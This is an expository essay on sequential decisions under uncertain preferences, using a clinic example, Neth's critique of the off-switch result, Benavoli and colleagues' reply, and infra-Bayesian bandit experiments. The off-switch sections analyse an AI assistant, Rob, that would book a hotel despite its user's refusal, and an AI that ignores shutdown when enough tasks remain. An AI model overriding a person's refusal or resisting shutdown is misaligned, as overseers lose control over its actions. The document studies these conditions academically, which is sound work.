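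An AI can easily keep a record, and the loss from the swaps is certain, so the memory rule is a sensible minimum. But it doesn't stop a system from being too cautious over a long series of decisions.

### Caution repeated every month

A system that applies maximin separately each month always runs C, so patients get an average score of 0.42. If it alternates A and B instead, the average is 0.45 + 0.1w, which is at least 0.48 anywhere in the region. Alternating is equivalent to the random mixture of A and B in the single-choice case, with months replacing the random draw. This result assumes that scores add up over the months and that the weight stays the same.

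Alternating also helps a system that uses minimax regret. Choosing A every month can lead to an average regret as high as 0.36, but choosing A for three months in every five and B for the other two lowers that maximum to 0.216. A system that averages over the weights gains nothing by alternating, because A has the highest average value each month.

The gain from alternating depends on whether the worst case is fixed once for the whole series or chosen afresh at each step:

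fixed once: the minimum over w of [v(x₁, w) + v(x₂, w) + …]

chosen afresh: [the minimum over w of v(x₁, w)] + [the minimum over w of v(x₂, w)] + …

The second figure can never be higher than the first. For C, both are 0.42 a month. For alternating A and B, the first is 0.48 and the second is 0.28, because the second uses w = 0.3 whenever the clinic runs A and w = 0.8 whenever it runs B.

If one health authority has a single tradeoff that the system doesn't know, the fixed version is right. If the system serves a different person each time, it can be wrong about each of them in a different direction, and a good month for one doesn't make up for a bad month for another. Treating the worst case as renewed when it is fixed lowers the clinic's guaranteed value by 0.06 a month. The opposite mistake could leave the clinic 0.14 a month below C.

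Planning is easier when the worst case is renewed each month. Twelve monthly choices among four plans give about 16.8 million possible series, but a program can work back from the last month and solve each month separately, a technique called *dynamic programming*. With a fixed weight, the best choice for one month depends on the others. Suppose the system plans to run A and then B, with a guaranteed total of 0.96. After the first month, it considers only the month ahead and switches to C. This lowers the guaranteed total to 0.72, less than the 0.84 from running C twice. To avoid this, the system has to add the scores it has already earned on each criterion to those it expects from each plan, and compare the totals.

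Troffaes recommends using maximality or E-admissibility to decide which options to keep in sequential problems, because dynamic programming is exponentially faster and doesn't work with interval dominance. Interval dominance fails because an uncertain first month widens the range of every total. When applied to both months together, it may therefore keep a plan that it would exclude for the second month alone.

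### Why free information can look harmful

When a system faces a long series of choices, an answer from the person helps with every later one, so the system should be more willing to ask than for a single decision. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes things worse in expectation for an agent that maximises expected value. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) lists the conditions for this result, which include that learning leaves the agent's options and values unchanged and that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule.

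Maximin over a region of weights is safe too, provided the answers are truthful. Each answer only removes weights, and shrinking the region can't lower a plan's minimum value. Maximin can stop being safe when the system also has a set of probabilities, because an observation can widen that set whatever the result. This is called *dilation*.

Suppose the clinic system has learned from similar authorities that w is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8. The person has ticked a box for plan A or plan B on a form, but the labels may have been swapped. The chance of a swap is known only to be between 10 and 90 per cent.

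| | Average w | Lowest expected value of A | Lowest expected value of B | Lowest expected value of C | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading the form | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.42 | A |
| The form says A | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.42 | C |
| The form says B | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.42 | C |

The system can predict that it will switch to C whatever the form says. Before reading the form, it values C at 0.13 less than A, so it prefers not to read it. Lotteries reduce the loss to 0.05 but don't remove it. The problem also arises when the labels are right at least half the time. The system then follows the form, which guarantees it an expected value of only 0.505, still less than 0.55.

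Troffaes reports that Seidenfeld has argued against maximin in sequential problems and compared it with E-admissibility. In the clinic, E-admissibility doesn't force the loss, because A is still permissible after either reply. The system can read the form and run A anyway. A maximin system could do the same only by deciding on A beforehand and keeping to it.

### Neth's objection to the off-switch result

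In the off-switch game, an AI that is uncertain about a person's preferences gains by letting that person decide. Neth argues that this result depends on strong assumptions and gives two reasons why an AI might not defer.

The first is that it might not value learning. An agent with sets of probabilities may refuse free information. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may also refuse, because it gives more weight to the chance that the evidence is misleading. Even an ordinary expected-value maximiser can refuse if it isn't certain to follow Bayes' rule. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so real systems will at best approximate it. Neth adds that for any chance of failing to update correctly, however small, there is some situation in which refusing information is better.

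The second reason applies even to an agent that satisfies all of Good's conditions. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so deferring gains only 0.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, deferring is worth

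0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which is below 40 once ε is above about 1.2 per cent. The clinic system, which is much less sure of itself, would tolerate far more error. With w uniform and no other drawback to deferring, it gains as long as the person picks the wrong plan less than about 31 per cent of the time.

The example also shows that deferring differs from learning, because an AI can value information and still not let a person stop it. If ε is 2 per cent and Alice says no, Rob still thinks there is about a 16 per cent chance that she would like the hotel, and booking it is worth about 2.8 on average. Rob therefore has no objection to hearing her answer, but he would book the hotel even if she said no.

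One could reply that Rob is right to book anyway, because Alice's refusal may be misleading and she could gain far more from the hotel than she could lose. Neth agrees that booking looks acceptable if Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly, and getting an AI's starting beliefs right is presumably just as hard.

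### The reply from Benavoli and colleagues

Benavoli and colleagues answer the point about sets of probabilities by arguing that an AI can learn about a person using a single, precise probability distribution over their possible preferences, even if that person's preferences are incomplete. In one example, their program learned two competing utility functions from 100 simulated choices in which the chooser could keep several options.

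This removes dilation, because the AI's own beliefs are no longer a set. But somebody has to supply the missing numbers. In the clinic, the system would need a single figure for the chance that the labels on the form are reversed, and it has no evidence for any particular figure.

Their other replies concede more. They answer the objection that exact updating is too hard by saying that approximate updating is still better than ignoring uncertainty. That is a good reason to build such systems, but it doesn't restore a guarantee that the systems will defer. They also point out that their model allows for human mistakes from the start, but in that model an AI facing an error-prone person defers only when the benefit outweighs the mistakes, which is close to what Neth says. They accept that how an AI should update its beliefs over time is an open problem.

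Benavoli and colleagues make a stronger proposal for shutdown commands, based on considering many tasks at once. Suppose designers give an AI a bonus of 5 for obeying a shutdown command, and each task it finishes is worth 1. The AI obeys if three tasks are left but not if six are. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. They therefore propose a *lexicographic* ranking, which compares options first by whether they comply with the command and uses the value of the tasks only to break ties.

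Obedience then doesn't depend on what the AI expects to learn from the person, so the AI doesn't need to make Neth's calculation when it gets a clear command to shut down. Such strict priorities work badly for vaguer rules. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an AI that gave "do not kill" absolute priority might refuse to drive. Strict priorities also don't help with ordinary decisions about deferring, such as whether to ask the person about plans A and B.

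### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. The agent keeps a set of probability distributions, judges each policy by its worst case, and updates in a way meant to keep later choices consistent with the original plan. After an observation, the agent still includes in its calculation the value it would have received in the outcomes that the observation ruled out.

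The mislabelled form shows why this helps. Suppose the plan was to read the form and run A whatever the result. If the form reads A and the labels are probably wrong, running A now looks bad, but it would have done correspondingly well if the form had read B. Counting both cases, A is still worth 0.55, while switching to C could be worth as little as 0.385. The system therefore sticks with A and has no reason to avoid the form, though it doesn't use what it reads there either.

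In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working version. Their agents chose repeatedly between two arms of a slot machine. In one experiment, the chance of a reward could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the first arm had given more rewards for a long time, because past results don't help predict the next step if an adversary can reset the odds.

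The Bayesian agents in the comparison had worse worst-case results, but each began certain of one extreme combination of odds. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

In a second experiment, the conditions stayed fixed throughout each run. One arm paid off 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the higher expected value.

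| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Caution gave no advantage over a Bayesian with accurate beliefs, but it prevented very large losses when the Bayesian's beliefs were badly wrong. When the world was mostly safe, the cautious agent had a regret of 39.6. Each pull of the weaker arm loses 0.4 on average there, so the agent pulled it about 99 times. It almost never used the better arm, to avoid a danger that was usually absent. Its regret also kept growing in proportion to the number of choices, so its average loss per choice would not have fallen in a longer run.

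These were very simple problems in which an action never changed the agent's next situation. The sets contained probabilities of known rewards, whereas the clinic's region contains possible weights. The second experiment also favored caution because the agent could lose 1,000, while ordinary gains were at most 1, but the most the clinic's system can lose in a month by choosing A, B or C is 0.54.
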